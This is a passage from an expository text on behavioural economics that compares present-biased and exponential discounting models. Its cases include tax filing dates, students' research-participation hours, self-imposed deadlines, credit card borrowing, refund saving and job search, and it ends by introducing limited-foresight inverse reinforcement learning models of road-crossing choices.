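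A less extreme combination would work about as well. The patient exponential planner's behaviour depends almost entirely on the product α(1 − δ)(b − c). Multiplying the shocks by ten and lowering δ from 0.99999 to 0.9999 leaves this product unchanged, so the filing dates and the response to the payments stay nearly the same. The planner now discounts by about 4% a year, and the relative convenience of filing and waiting has a standard deviation of about $18, or two hours' pay. That is plausible at centres where the queue can be long.

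The average cost could also change during the season. Filers need documents such as wage statements, and some of these might not have arrived early in the season, so Martinez and colleagues dropped the earliest returns. Their model keeps the average cost constant after that. A model with a different average cost for each day could match the overall filing pattern with almost any β. An exclusion restriction might help, as in the mammography study, but they know of no suitable variable in their data.

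Forgetting is another possible explanation, which the draft does not model. Suppose people would file on any day they thought of it, but early in the season only 3% of them think of it each day. If news reports and conversations about the deadline then remind nearly everyone in April, filing will surge even though nobody has chosen to wait. Present bias, patience and forgetting would all produce similar filing dates, but they call for different policies. A reminder helps a forgetful person but may not help someone who is waiting for a free afternoon.

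The 2008 test doesn't rule out forgetting, because the IRS notice about the payments also reminded people to file. The size of the payment might help separate the effect of the money from the effect of the reminder. A reminder should work about equally well for someone due $300 and someone due $1,200, whereas the patient exponential planner would file about a third of a day earlier for each extra $100. The regressions in the draft compare people who qualified with those who didn't, so they don't test whether larger payments had larger effects.

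### Do people who look present-biased file later?

For some filers, Martinez and colleagues also had an independent measure of present bias. At one centre in 2007 and 2008, people who came to file could fill in price lists. They chose between $50 later and a smaller amount sooner, ranging from $49 down to $14. One list compared today with a month from now, and another compared six months with seven. One person in ten received the payment from one of their choices by posted money order.

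Of the 1,114 people with usable answers, 32% were less patient about today than about six months ahead, which Martinez and colleagues classify as present-biased. Another 10% showed the opposite pattern, and 58% switched at the same point in both lists. The present-biased group filed 2.55 days later than the others (standard error 1.14). The exponential model predicted almost no difference between the groups, so their refunds or payment methods do not explain the later filing.

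This is better evidence for present bias than the shape of the deadline rush, because the measure doesn't depend on the filing model. It also suggests that we can learn something about when people do unpleasant work from their choices about money, even when the "immediate" payment arrives by post.

The relationship is weak, though. Being classified as present-biased accounts for only about 0.4% of the variation in filing dates. People who showed no present bias filed 7.7 days later on average than the exponential model predicted, and the error was about 2.6 days larger for the present-biased group. Most of the model's error therefore appears even in people whom the experiment did not classify as present-biased.

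Part of the problem may be that a few price-list answers measure present bias poorly. Meier and Sprenger, in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, studied the same kind of choices over two years. Average discount estimates did not change, but Martinez and colleagues put the correlation between one person's choices a year apart at only about 0.5. Such noise usually makes a real relationship look weaker than it is. But everyone answered on the day they came to file, so if April filers are shorter of cash or more hurried than February filers, this could affect their answers as well as their filing dates.

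The filing records contain no plans made in advance, but *Time-Inconsistency and Saving*, a field experiment with low-income tax filers, compared advance and immediate choices. Some filers decided well ahead, and others on the spot, whether to put their refund into an account they could not draw on for a time. Those deciding on the spot were much more likely to prefer the earlier money. The estimated β was 0.34 and δ was 1.08 over eight months. This gap between advance and immediate choices is more direct evidence of present bias than the filing dates provide. However, the β of 0.34 is far below 0.92, so an analyst could not safely apply the estimate from one decision to the other, even among similar people.

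## Students completing required hours over a semester

A tax return gives the analyst one filing date per person. When a task comes in many small pieces, the analyst can also see how the work builds up, which may differ greatly between two people who finish on the same day. Zhang and Ma (2024), in *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world*, studied such a task at New York University. Students in an introductory psychology course had to take part in seven hours of research studies during a 109-day semester. Most sessions lasted half an hour or an hour, about 15 hours of sessions were available per student, and finishing early brought no extra credit.

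### Impatience about money and late work

Zhang and Ma measured lateness by the average day on which a student completed each half-hour of work. A student who does half an hour every seventh day and finishes on day 98 scores 52.5, while one who does everything on day 98 scores 98. The students' scores ranged from 19 to 101, with an average of about 50.

Two weeks after the semester, each student made 51 choices between receiving $10 to $34 today and receiving $25 to $35 in 1 to 180 days. One of these choices could determine a real bonus. Zhang and Ma fitted a hyperbolic discount rate k to each student's choices, with softmax noise. The most patient student discounted a reward 30 days away by 1%, and the most impatient by 88%.

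Students who discounted future money more steeply did their hours later in the semester. Among 84 students, the correlation between lateness and the logarithm of the discount parameter k was 0.28 (p = 0.009), so impatience about money accounts for about 8% of the variation in lateness. After controlling for age and gender, the estimated gap between the most and least patient students is about 23 days.

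The correlation between k and the day students finished was only 0.21 (p = 0.061). Zhang and Ma suggest that whole trajectories give a more sensitive measure than finishing dates. That may be right, but with 84 students the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.28 runs from about 0.07 to 0.47, so the two correlations could easily be equal.

The sample also leaves out some of the students most relevant to procrastination. Of the 194 surveyed, Zhang and Ma excluded 80 who did extra hours and 21 who did fewer than seven. Some of those 21 had written papers instead, but the group would also include anyone who put off the sessions for too long and missed the requirement.

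The result suggests that discounting is related to late work, but it doesn't show which planner the students resemble. Zhang and Ma fitted only the hyperbolic curve, and every question included money today as an option, so no student chose between two future dates. An exponential planner with a low δ would also take the money today and work late.

### Optimal ways to be late

Chebolu and Dayan (2024), in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, built planner models of the same semester. They included the students who did extra hours, for a total of 173 trajectories, and clustered these into eight groups. Some groups finished early and some worked steadily. Others worked mostly in the middle of the semester, at both the start and the end, or in a rush at the deadline.

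In the model, the state is the number of half-hour units a student has completed, from 0 to 22, over a 16-week semester. Each week the student decides how many units to attempt. Each attempt succeeds with probability η, the student's efficacy, since other commitments may get in the way. Each attempt also carries a penalty of 0.3 for effort and 0.1 for lost leisure. The 14 required units bring a reward of 4 each and the extra ones 1 each, but students get nothing until they have completed 14. Chebolu and Dayan tried two versions of the reward's timing, because some students may feel rewarded as soon as they reach 14 units and others only when the semester ends. Choices follow a softmax with α = 7.

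If the credit comes at the end of the semester, an exponential planner with δ = 0.9 per week leaves the work until late. The credit arrives on the same date whenever the student works, so waiting postpones only the effort. Seen from the first week, an attempt has a disutility of 0.4 if the student makes it now and 0.4 × 0.9^15 ≈ 0.08 in the last week. In the ten-day task, waiting also postponed the reward, so an exponential planner acted at once. With δ = 1, waiting gains nothing and risks running out of time, so the planner works early.

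Efficacy determines how late a student can safely start. A student with η = 0.8 who attempts all 22 units in the last week has a 0.98 probability of completing at least 14. With η = 0.3, the probability is about 0.001, so the student has to begin weeks earlier. In the simulations, students who underestimated their efficacy began earlier than they needed to, which produced a burst of work in the middle of the semester.

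The opposite mistake, overestimating η, is more serious. A student with η = 0.5 who believes it is 0.8 and leaves everything to the last week expects a 98% chance of success but has only a 14% chance. An analyst who saw the missed requirement might conclude that the student hardly cared about the credit.

A δ of 0.9 per week reduces the value of a reward 30 days away by 36%, which is well within the range Zhang and Ma measured with money. But it reduces the value of a reward a year away by 99.6%, which is hard to believe of someone who has enrolled in a degree.

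Delay can also be optimal without discounting. Some students said they had waited for studies that interested them. In Chebolu and Dayan's model, an interesting study has a 5% chance of appearing each week, and a student with δ = 1 waits for one if it is enjoyable enough. There is a 54% chance that one appears by the last week, so nearly half the students who wait would end up doing dull studies at the deadline. A student with δ = 0.9 does the dull studies straight away. More patient students therefore finish later in this model, the reverse of what Zhang and Ma found on average. A few such students could still help explain why Zhang and Ma's correlation was weak.

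The best schedule also depends on the shape of the effort cost. Spreading the work out is best if long hours in one week are especially tiring, but doing everything at once is better if getting started is the worst part. *Procrastination in Rational Agents* (Zhang and Ma, 2019) gives an example in which the effort cost of a task is 0.40 when it is finished in one day and 0.57 when it is split over two. When the reward comes after the deadline, an agent with this kind of cost and any δ below 1 does the whole task on the last day.

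### When delay calls for an inconsistent planner

If students feel rewarded as soon as they complete 14 units, waiting delays the credit as well as the effort, so discounting gives them a reason to hurry. They can still start slowly if they discount steeply and find long weeks very tiring, but they won't leave nearly everything to the end. To produce a deadline rush in this version, which has no interesting studies, Chebolu and Dayan discounted effort more steeply than credit.

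Suppose a job costs 6 in effort and pays 10 on the same day, with a weekly discount factor δ of 0.5 for effort and 0.9 for pay. Doing it now is worth 4, next week 9 − 3 = 6, in two weeks 8.1 − 1.5 = 6.6, and in three weeks about 6.5. The best plan is to do it in two weeks, but when that week comes, the person faces the same values and postpones it again. Chebolu and Dayan's simulated student, with the same two discount factors, first plans to start two weeks later and then keeps postponing the start until the deadline. A large enough reward prevents this delay. If the job paid 40, doing it now would be worth 34 and doing it next week 33.

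This planner is time-inconsistent but differs from the quasi-hyperbolic one. A quasi-hyperbolic student who could do the work and collect the credit in the same week would have no reason to wait, because β discounts later effort and later credit equally. But if the credit comes at the end of the semester, a naive student with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 keeps putting the work off, like the naive agent in the film example. That student's trajectory can look the same as that of an exponential planner with δ = 0.9.

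Some direct evidence suggests that people discount effort separately from rewards. Le Bouc and Pessiglione (2022), in *A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior*, found that people who discounted future effort more steeply chose "tomorrow" over "now" more often in the laboratory and took longer to send in forms from home. Discount rates for rewards had no significant relationship with either behavior. But these samples had only about 40 people, so the study could easily have missed a correlation as weak as 0.28.

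Chebolu and Dayan compared their simulated trajectories with the students' by eye. They did not estimate any parameters, so they had no likelihoods to compare, could not check whether fitting would recover known parameters from simulated data, and did not predict held-out trajectories. Their simulations show that each mechanism could produce some of the patterns, and that several could produce the same pattern. For example, more than one type of planner rushes at the deadline, as with the tax filers.

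*Now or later* also fits a reinforcement learning model to the students' trajectories. It reports that discounting, effort and efficacy all help to explain the delays, and that discount factors inferred from the work correlate with those from the money choices. This correlation is a useful check on the inferred discounting because it compares two kinds of behaviour. It does not show whether a present-biased planner would predict the work better than an exponential one.

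Chebolu and Dayan suggest changes to the task that would separate the explanations. The table shows when each mechanism predicts that students would work.

| Explanation for late work | Credit given on completion | Same, with only dull studies | Same, with much larger credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting of distant credit | Early | Early | Early |
| Waiting for interesting studies | Late | Early | Early |
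| Effort discounted more steeply than credit | Late | Late | Early |

### How much did the student want the credit?

An analyst who sees only that a student missed the requirement has to consider more than one value for the credit, as in the one-off task. If the last required session lowers a student's utility by 1 unit and the credit arrives a week later, skipping the session implies that the credit is worth less than 1.11 to an exponential student with δ = 0.9, but less than 1.43 to a present-biased student with β = 0.7 and δ = 1.

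For students who finish late, the two planner models can imply the same value for the credit but differ on whether the delay was a mistake. Students in Zhang and Ma's study strongly agreed that postponing sessions increased the risk of missing the requirement (an average rating of 6.2 out of 7). An exponential planner accepts that risk in return for postponing the effort, while a present-biased student may be taking a risk that they would have rejected in advance.

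Plans recorded during the semester could help, as with mammography, because a naive student would keep intending to start soon. Zhang and Ma asked students afterwards how much they had procrastinated, and their answers correlated with actual lateness at 0.68. This shows that the students knew they had worked late, but not that they had meant to work earlier. Some economists use the word "procrastination" only for unplanned delay. *Procrastination and Impatience* mentions this usage but does not adopt it.

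### Students who asked for deadlines

In *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, Bisin and Hyndman (2019) looked for evidence of present bias in whether students wanted to restrict themselves. The students alphabetized lists of 150 or 200 words online. Some had a week to do one list for $20, and others had two weeks to do up to three lists for $15 each. Students were paid soon after finishing each list, so delaying the work also delayed the payment. Before starting, some students could set themselves binding deadlines earlier than the final one.

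An exponential planner would not set an early deadline, because it only takes away the chance to wait for a more convenient day. But 31% of students set one for the single list, and 33% to 62%, depending on the session, set one for the first of three lists. These choices are better evidence of present bias than the completion dates, which Bisin and Hyndman consider weak evidence, for the reason Heidhues and Strack give.

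The deadlines did not raise completion rates. With a single list, 57% of students who could set a deadline finished, compared with 46% of those who could not, but the difference was not statistically significant. With three lists, students completed 47% of the tasks when they had only the final deadline, 41% when the researchers imposed earlier ones, and 37% when students could choose their own. The difference between 47% and 37% was significant. Mistakes were common, and students with early deadlines had less time to correct them. Most who gave up on the first list never tried the second. The students had also been far too confident. They put their chance of finishing all three lists at 83% to 90%, but at most 38% in any group finished the third.

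Bisin and Hyndman used survey answers to predict who would set a deadline, instead of estimating β for each student. They classified anyone with a predicted probability above 50% as present-biased, which was 42% of the sample. With one list, these students finished later than the others, although about as many had finished by the end. With three lists, the two groups' timing was nearly identical.

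A model with one fixed β per person has trouble explaining this. With β = 0.8, about what laboratory experiments on work find, a student does the single list on the last day if avoiding the effort is worth less than $16 to them. For an exponential student, the threshold is $20. Finishing the first of three lists makes two more payments available, which gives everyone a reason to start promptly and might hide some of the bias. But nothing follows the third list, so the same proportional gap should reappear on the last day, with thresholds of $12 and $15. The model therefore predicts some delay on the third list, unless the students who got that far were unusually disciplined.

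Bisin and Hyndman think that repeated tasks prompt students to control themselves, for example by planning ahead or setting mental deadlines. If so, the same person may act as if β were 0.8 for one task and 1 for a series of them. The students still asked for deadlines when they had three lists, so they seem to have underestimated their own self-control. Bisin and Hyndman call this partial naivety, although naive people usually overestimate their self-control.

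The classification is rough, however. Students who set deadlines described themselves as less conscientious, but they also had more assignments and spent more time socialising, so some of those classified as present-biased may simply have been busy. The classification was right for about 80% of students, but these were the same students whose choices Bisin and Hyndman had used to build it. Only 26 students in the single-list group were classified as present-biased, and no student did both versions of the experiment.

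If the result holds up, β can vary between tasks for the same person, not just between similar people such as the tax filers. Someone who estimated β = 0.8 from single errands and applied it to students who controlled themselves across three lists would infer that a $15 payment was worth $18.75 to the students. Using β = 1 from the three lists for a single errand would instead make the $20 payment seem worth only $16.

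## Household borrowing, saving and job search

Many American households borrow on credit cards at high interest while building wealth in homes and pension accounts. *Estimating Discount Functions with Consumption Choices over the Lifecycle* (Laibson, Lee and colleagues, 2023) documents both habits in survey data from 1995 to 2013, for households that had a credit card and whose head had finished high school but not college. Among those with a head aged 51 to 60, half carried card debt from month to month, and these borrowers' net wealth averaged 4.65 times the average income for their age. Card debt depends mainly on how people weigh this year against the next, and retirement wealth on how they weigh later years against each other. Data on both are therefore more informative about β and δ than a filing date is.

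After adjusting for inflation and for debts erased by bankruptcy, credit card borrowing costs about 10.6% a year. Laibson and colleagues assume that homes and pensions return 5%. Suppose a household spends the same amount every year and discounts exponentially. It borrows a dollar only if 1.106δ is below 1, so δ must be below 0.904. It puts a dollar into a pension only if 1.05δ is above 1, so δ must be above 0.952. No δ satisfies both conditions, just as none could explain the choices between $100 and $110 in the first example.

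With β = 0.53 and δ = 0.99, the household borrows because 1.106βδ is about 0.58, which is less than 1. It also intends to save from next year on, because 1.05δ is about 1.04, which is more than 1. In practice it saves in unusually good years, when another dollar of spending adds little. β doesn't affect its choice of account, because savings in either account are for later, so it chooses the one that pays more. A naive household doesn't expect to need the money soon, while a sophisticated one may also like that the money will be hard to withdraw.

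Real incomes vary, though, and an exponential household could run up card debt after a bad year without selling its house. Laibson and colleagues simulate households' whole adult lives to find out whether this could happen often enough to explain the survey results.

### Matching simulated households to real ones

Each year from age 20 to 90, the simulated household decides how much to spend and how much to move into or out of two accounts. Its income changes with age and with random shocks, some of which last for years. The number of children and other dependents also changes, and the household cares about leaving a bequest.

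The liquid account earns 2% a year, and the household can overdraw it at 10.6% interest, up to a credit limit. The illiquid account represents homes and pensions. Each year it provides consumption worth 5% of its value, as a house does for the people living in it. But the household loses about 44% of any withdrawal at age 30, 25% at 50 and 13% at 60.

Each year's utility per person is

u(x) = (x^(1−ρ) − 1) / (1 − ρ)

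where x is consumption per person and ρ is relative risk aversion. A higher ρ makes an extra dollar matter less to someone who already spends a lot, so the household dislikes both risk and uneven spending more. In the main version the household is naive, and its present lasts a year.

This model gives no convenient formula for the probability of a household's choices, so Laibson and colleagues use the method of simulated moments. A moment here is an average that the analyst can calculate in both the real and the simulated data. Their sixteen moments are the share of households with card debt, average card debt, borrowers' wealth and non-borrowers' wealth, each calculated for four age groups.

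For each trial set of β, δ and ρ, they solve the household's problem backwards from age 90, simulate 10,000 households with random incomes, and calculate the same sixteen averages. They then measure the misfit:

q = Σ ((simulated moment − observed moment) / standard error)²

The estimates are the values of β, δ and ρ that minimize q. For example, 64.0% of surveyed households in their twenties carry card debt, with a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. A simulated share of 60.5% adds about 3 to q, and a share of 30.9% adds about 248.

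### What the exponential model gets wrong

The best estimates are β = 0.53 (standard error 0.11) and δ = 0.989 (standard error 0.005). The estimate of β is 4.1 standard errors below 1, so Laibson and colleagues reject exponential discounting at the 1% level. When they fix β at 1, the estimate of δ falls to 0.960 and q rises from 77 to 760.

| | 21–30 | 31–40 | 41–50 | 51–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
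| **Households with card debt** | | | | |
| Observed | 64.0% | 62.9% | 58.8% | 50.3% |
| Present-biased model | 60.5% | 58.5% | 52.3% | 47.5% |
| Exponential model | 30.9% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 25.7% |
| **Average card debt, share of income** | | | | |
| Observed | 11.1% | 9.6% | 11.0% | 10.4% |
| Present-biased model | 10.3% | 11.7% | 12.4% | 11.6% |
| Exponential model | 4.4% | 5.1% | 5.9% | 3.4% |
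| **Wealth of borrowers, years of income** | | | | |
| Observed | 1.22 | 1.87 | 3.38 | 4.65 |
| Present-biased model | 0.91 | 1.41 | 2.64 | 4.72 |
| Exponential model | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.94 | 3.81 |
| **Wealth of non-borrowers, years of income** | | | | |
| Observed | 1.66 | 2.80 | 4.61 | 8.07 |
| Present-biased model | 2.32 | 3.25 | 4.63 | 7.48 |
| Exponential model | 2.02 | 2.85 | 3.97 | 5.36 |

The exponential model predicts about half as many borrowers as there are in the survey. The four borrowing shares account for nearly three-quarters of its misfit. Lowering the discount factor δ would increase predicted borrowing but reduce predicted wealth, which is already too low in most age groups.

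The present-biased model also fits the data imperfectly, giving young non-borrowers too much wealth and predicting slightly too few borrowers at every age. A formal test rejects both models at the 1% level, so the gaps are larger than sampling error would be likely to produce. The observed amounts of card debt are uncertain too, because people under-report their debt in the survey and Laibson and colleagues double the reported amounts.

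These comparisons use the same averages that the researchers fitted, but one of their checks comes close to a held-out test. They refitted the present-biased model to the eight wealth averages alone, which gave β = 0.76. The refitted model predicts that 41% to 44% of households borrow, depending on age. These figures are too low, but at every age they are closer to the survey than the exponential model's predictions, even though that model was fitted to the borrowing data as well. An exponential model fitted only to wealth would presumably predict even less borrowing, since its parameters would not be adjusted to match the borrowing data.

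The reverse check, which fitted the present-biased model only to card debt, gave β = 0.48. The fitted model predicts that borrowers in their forties have wealth of 2.17 years of income, but the survey figure is 3.38. The model therefore captures something common to the debt and wealth data, although neither alone predicts the other accurately.

### The estimate depends on interest rates

The estimate of β changes completely if card debt is cheaper. An influential 2014 exponential model by Greg Kaplan and Giovanni Violante sets the real return at about −1.5% on liquid savings and 6.3% on illiquid wealth, and the cost of borrowing at 6%. At these rates, a household in the steady-spending example borrows if δ is below 0.943 and invests if δ is above 0.941, so an exponential planner with a δ between these values does both.

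Laibson and colleagues re-estimated their own model with these rates. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Real rates on card debt, liquid savings and illiquid wealth | β | δ | Risk aversion ρ | Misfit q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.6%, 2.0%, 5.0% | 0.53 (0.11) | 0.989 (0.005) | 1.94 (0.44) | 77 |
| Same rates, β fixed at 1 | 1 | 0.960 (0.005) | 1.47 (0.23) | 760 |
| 6.0%, −1.5%, 6.3% | 1.04 (0.04) | 0.950 (0.007) | 1.30 (0.29) | 172 |
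| Same rates, β fixed at 1 | 1 | 0.955 (0.007) | 1.96 (0.81) | 172 |

With the cheaper debt, estimating β instead of fixing it at 1 barely improves the fit. An analyst who knew households' balance sheets but not their borrowing rates therefore couldn't tell a present-biased household with expensive debt from an exponential one with cheap debt.

Unlike preferences, interest rates can be looked up. Laibson and colleagues calculated the 10.6% rate from published card rates, while Kaplan and Violante chose their borrowing rate to make their model match observed borrowing. The exponential model with cheap debt also wrongly predicts that the share of borrowers rises from 53% in people's twenties to 77% in their fifties. In the survey, it falls from 64% to 50%.

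However, people's behaviour depends on the return they expect, and they may be wrong about it. Laibson and colleagues modelled an exponential household that expects illiquid wealth to return 10% when it really returns 5%. This assumption reduces q from 760 to 148, so mistaken optimism about house prices or pensions could explain much of what looks like present bias. The same difficulty arose in the mammography example, where doubt about the benefit of screening looked like discounting.

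A mixture of patient and impatient exponential households fits the survey data less well. The best mixture has an average δ of 0.87 and a q of 364. It predicts enough borrowing by people in their fifties, but it predicts that those borrowers have wealth worth only 2.36 years of income, about half the observed amount. The impatient households borrow and the patient ones save, whereas many households in the survey do both.

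Laibson and colleagues' estimate of β varies with their other assumptions but does not come close to 1, and in most of their checks it falls between 0.3 and 0.8. A model with sophisticated households fits the data at least as well as one with naive households, and gives β = 0.57 when ρ is 2, but they warn that its calculations are numerically fragile. The estimated short-run discount rate rose from 40% a year in the 2007 version to 64.5% in the 2023 manuscript, while the long-run rate fell from 4.3% to 1.1%.

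### What changes besides patience

Fixing β at 1 also lowers the estimate of risk aversion, ρ, from 1.94 to 1.47. A household with equal chances of spending $30,000 or $60,000 next year would accept a guaranteed $40,100 instead if ρ were 1.94, but would want at least $41,300 if ρ were 1.47. Both amounts are well below the average of $45,000, so an analyst who used the wrong planner would still have a reasonable idea of how much the household dislikes risk.

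The direction of this change is not reliable. With the cheaper debt, fixing β raises ρ instead. In Laibson and colleagues' August 2023 draft, which used a slightly different sample and counted more kinds of card debt, ρ also rose, from 1.32 to 1.42. This rise is small compared with the standard errors. The other two changes, 0.47 and 0.66, are larger, but the underlying estimates are too imprecise to show which way ρ should move.

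The choice of planner matters much more for how the household seems to value its old age. In the exponential model, consumption 30 years from now has a weight of 0.960^30, or about 0.29. In the present-biased model with β set to 1, as the long-run criterion requires, the weight is 0.989^30, or about 0.72. An analyst using the present-biased model and the long-run criterion would therefore value a given gain in retirement, relative to spending today, about two and a half times as highly as one using the exponential model. Under the household's immediate preferences, the weight would be 0.38, much closer to the exponential model's 0.29.

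The case for making people save more depends on the welfare criterion as well as on the degree of present bias, β. Bernheim's objection to favouring the long-run self applies here too, because we can't tell from a household's balance sheet whether it would regret its card debt.

### Deciding in December or in February

*Time-Inconsistency and Saving*, the tax-refund experiment by Damon Jones and Aprajit Mahajan mentioned earlier, records what people had planned to do, which a balance sheet doesn't. Jones and Mahajan worked with a free tax-preparation service in New York, whose clients received an average refund of about $2,100. For many low-income families, the refund is the largest payment they receive all year.

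In the autumn of 2010, Jones and Mahajan randomly divided 833 clients into six groups. Three groups would decide at the tax office, typically in February, whether to put their refund into a savings account that stayed locked for about eight months. The other three stated their decision in advance. In each set of three, one group received no extra incentive to save, one could earn an extra payment at tax time, and one could earn it when the account unlocked in the autumn.

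The researchers could not make the advance decisions binding, so they offered a reward to people who later kept to them. This gave even sophisticated clients, who might expect to give in at the tax office, a reason to plan. It also meant the test didn't depend on clients asking for commitment.

β comes from comparing how well the early and late payments work. When people decide in February, a payment in October has a weight of βδ relative to one they receive at once. When they decide in December, both payments lie in the future, so β cancels and the relative weight is δ. With the estimates given earlier, β = 0.34 and δ = 1.08 over eight months, an October dollar was worth about 37 cents to someone deciding on the spot, and $1.08 to someone deciding in advance.

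A single exponential discount factor cannot account for both 0.37 and 1.08. The 1.08 figure is also odd because it implies that people would rather have the money later. It may be partly noise, or some people may have wanted to keep the money out of reach for a while.

These estimates assume that each extra dollar is worth the same, so they have no risk-aversion parameter that could change when β is fixed at 1. Jones and Mahajan also used a method that allows for risk aversion, based on how much people saved. It identified only the product βδ, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.49. An analyst using that method could assume β = 1 without worsening the fit and conclude that people were extremely impatient, with an eight-month δ in the same range.

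The evidence for β below 1 is also weaker than the estimate of 0.34 suggests. Many clients dropped out of the study, and those who stayed may not have been representative. When Jones and Mahajan calculated how much the dropouts could have distorted the result, they could no longer rule out a β of 1.

### Plans to pay off credit cards

*Sticking to Your Plan* (Kuchler and Pagel, 2019) studied 516 users of ReadyForZero, an online service for managing debt. The average user owed $13,808 on credit cards, nearly four times their monthly pay. When they joined, users stated how much they wanted to reduce their card debt each month, and the service then recorded their accounts for at least 180 days.

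For each dollar of planned repayment, the average user's debt fell by only 25 to 30 cents. The plans still predicted repayment, and once Kuchler and Pagel controlled for them, neither income nor initial debt significantly improved the prediction.

A small present bias can produce this kind of shortfall. At an interest rate of 13% a year, postponing a $100 repayment by two weeks costs about 50 cents. Suppose a user values each dollar of spending equally and can cut $100 from this pay period's spending or $100.50 from the next. A naive user with β = 0.95 and δ = 1 weighs a loss of 100 now against one of about 95.5 later, so they postpone the repayment and expect to make it next time. An exponential user with δ = 1 would repay at once.

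In this example, any β below about 0.995 leads to delay. With a one-year period and debt at 10.6%, the limit is about 0.90. This may help explain why the life-cycle estimate of β is so low. Laibson and colleagues use yearly periods to keep the computation manageable, and they expect that shorter periods would produce the same borrowing with a β closer to 1. Their estimate of 0.53 is therefore not directly comparable with a β from an experiment in which the present lasts a day.

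Broken plans don't prove present bias, because users may have lost income or entered an aspiration instead of a forecast. Kuchler and Pagel's main contribution was to measure present bias instead by how much each person's spending on things such as restaurant meals jumped after payday. A more impatient person spends more as soon as the money arrives.

They also checked whether the jump shrank when the person had more money available. In their model, it shrinks for a sophisticated person, who knows they may later waste money left over today, but not for a naive one. By this measure, about half the users were sophisticated.

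Plans predicted actual debt repayment much better for sophisticated users than for naive ones, as the theory implies. Among sophisticated users, those with larger payday jumps also repaid less.

This is a useful test because the spending pattern and the repayment record could have been unrelated. A habit of going out every second Friday might explain the payday spending, and overoptimism might explain the broken plans, but neither obviously explains why the two are related. Kuchler and Pagel considered several other explanations, including poor financial literacy and a lack of planning skills, and concluded that none accounted for the whole pattern.

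However, the study compares different kinds of user rather than the forecasts of fitted present-biased and exponential planners. It supports present bias as part of the explanation, but it doesn't show how much worse an exponential model would predict repayment or what that model would have to assume about risk. The users had also chosen to join a service for people with debts, so the results may not apply to card borrowers in general.

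### Looking for work

Unemployed people have to do the tedious work of searching now for a job that will pay later. They also have to decide how much to save while living on benefits that may run out. Low search effort could mean they are present-biased, discount the future steeply, or find searching very unpleasant.

The wages people accept can help distinguish naive present bias from exponential discounting. Suppose a job would pay $250 a week more than benefits for 50 weeks, starting next week, and that utility is proportional to money. A naive present-biased person with β = 0.58 and δ = 1 values the extra pay at 0.58 × $12,500 = $7,250. An exponential discounter with a weekly δ of 0.977 values it at about $7,300, so the two have almost the same incentive to search.

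Suppose each of them already has an offer of $500 a week and expects a firm offer of $507 next week. Waiting costs $250, because they receive benefits instead of wages for one more week, and gains $7 in each of the 49 weeks after that. The present-biased person waits, because the total gain of $343 exceeds the cost and β reduces both equally, as both lie in the future. The exponential person values the gain at only about $198 and the cost at $244, so they take the first offer.

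According to Laibson and colleagues, Paserman (2008) estimated β from how long people were unemployed and their reservation wages, the lowest wages they would accept. His estimates were 0.40 for low-income workers and 0.89 for high-income workers.

Fixing β at 1 would overstate the cost of searching. In a single decision to search, someone with β = 0.40 behaves like an exponential planner with the same δ whose search cost is 2.5 times as high. With β = 0.89, the equivalent cost is only 12% higher. The analyst could lower δ instead, but would then predict that people accept lower wages than they do.

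Reference dependence is another explanation for how job search changes over time. DellaVigna, Lindner, Reizer and Schmieder (2017) used it to model the behavior of unemployed Hungarians. In their model, people feel a loss when their income is below what they are used to, and the feeling fades as they get used to the lower income.

In a simple example, a person who earned 100 a month loses their job. They receive benefits of 60 a month for four months and 40 a month after that, and they spend it all. They are used to the average of their last two months' income, and each unit below that average feels like the loss of one extra unit. The table shows how much better off they would be in each month with their old income.

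| Month of unemployment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Gain from a job, standard model | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Gain from a job, with reference dependence | 80 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 60 |

In the standard model, the gain from finding a job rises once and stays at that level. With reference dependence, it is highest just after the job loss and just after the benefit cut, and declines after each. Discounting alone can't produce the second decline, whatever the values of β and δ, because the person's situation doesn't change after month 5.

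The standard model can still produce falling rates of job-finding if people differ in how hard they search, because those who search hardest find work first. To fit the Hungarian data this way, the model needs the group described at the start, whose elasticity of around 50 means that a 1% rise in the incentive would raise their search effort by more than half. Like the $2,199 cost of filing a tax return, this elasticity looks like a parameter compensating for something missing from the model. The standard model's failed forecasts for the earlier benefit reform, reported in DellaVigna's review, also suggest that something is missing. They are good evidence for reference dependence but weak evidence about β, because the two models did not differ in discounting.

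Impatience still matters in the reference-dependent model because it reduces saving. A patient person would anticipate the benefit cut and save, so their spending would hardly fall in month 5 and they would feel little loss. The model therefore produces the peaks in the table only if people save little. A low δ would reduce saving, but it would also make a job that lasts for years seem hardly worth finding. A low β reduces saving without lowering the value of the job's later years relative to its earlier ones. Laibson and colleagues report that DellaVigna and his co-authors estimated β at 0.58.

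Ganong and Noel (2019) provide more direct evidence on this point from how people spend when their unemployment benefits run out. They estimate that a quarter of unemployed households have a β of 0.5 and the rest have a β of 0.9. If that is right, a single β of 0.58 would describe neither group well.

Present bias seems to be stronger among poorer people in several of these studies. A summary by Benjamin Lockwood, which Laibson and colleagues cite, puts β at about 0.5 for low-income households and 0.9 for high-income ones. But Laibson and colleagues' own estimates by education are unstable. In their August 2023 draft, β was 0.27 for people who had not finished high school, 0.50 for high-school graduates and 0.83 for college graduates. Four months later, the estimates were 0.69, 0.53 and 0.79.

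Differences in circumstances could also look like differences in β. In a one-off decision to search, a worker with β = 0.89 behaves like one with β = 0.40 if searching costs the first worker 2.2 times as much, perhaps because they have no car or have to pay for childcare. An analyst who assumed that everyone had the same search cost would mistake the effect of that worker's higher costs for stronger present bias.

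## Road-crossing and driving tasks: limited foresight against discounted planning

Crossing a road has consequences within seconds, unlike a job search, which may take months to pay off. A pedestrian may choose badly simply by not thinking far enough ahead. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) fitted planners with limited foresight to people's choices in a road-crossing game and a driving game, and compared them with a planner that takes the whole future into account.

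### How a short horizon differs from discounting

A planner with a five-step horizon counts rewards up to four steps away and ignores later ones. Chan and colleagues included such planners among their simulated demonstrators, and they treat a short horizon, a low δ and hyperbolic discounting as three separate departures from rational planning.

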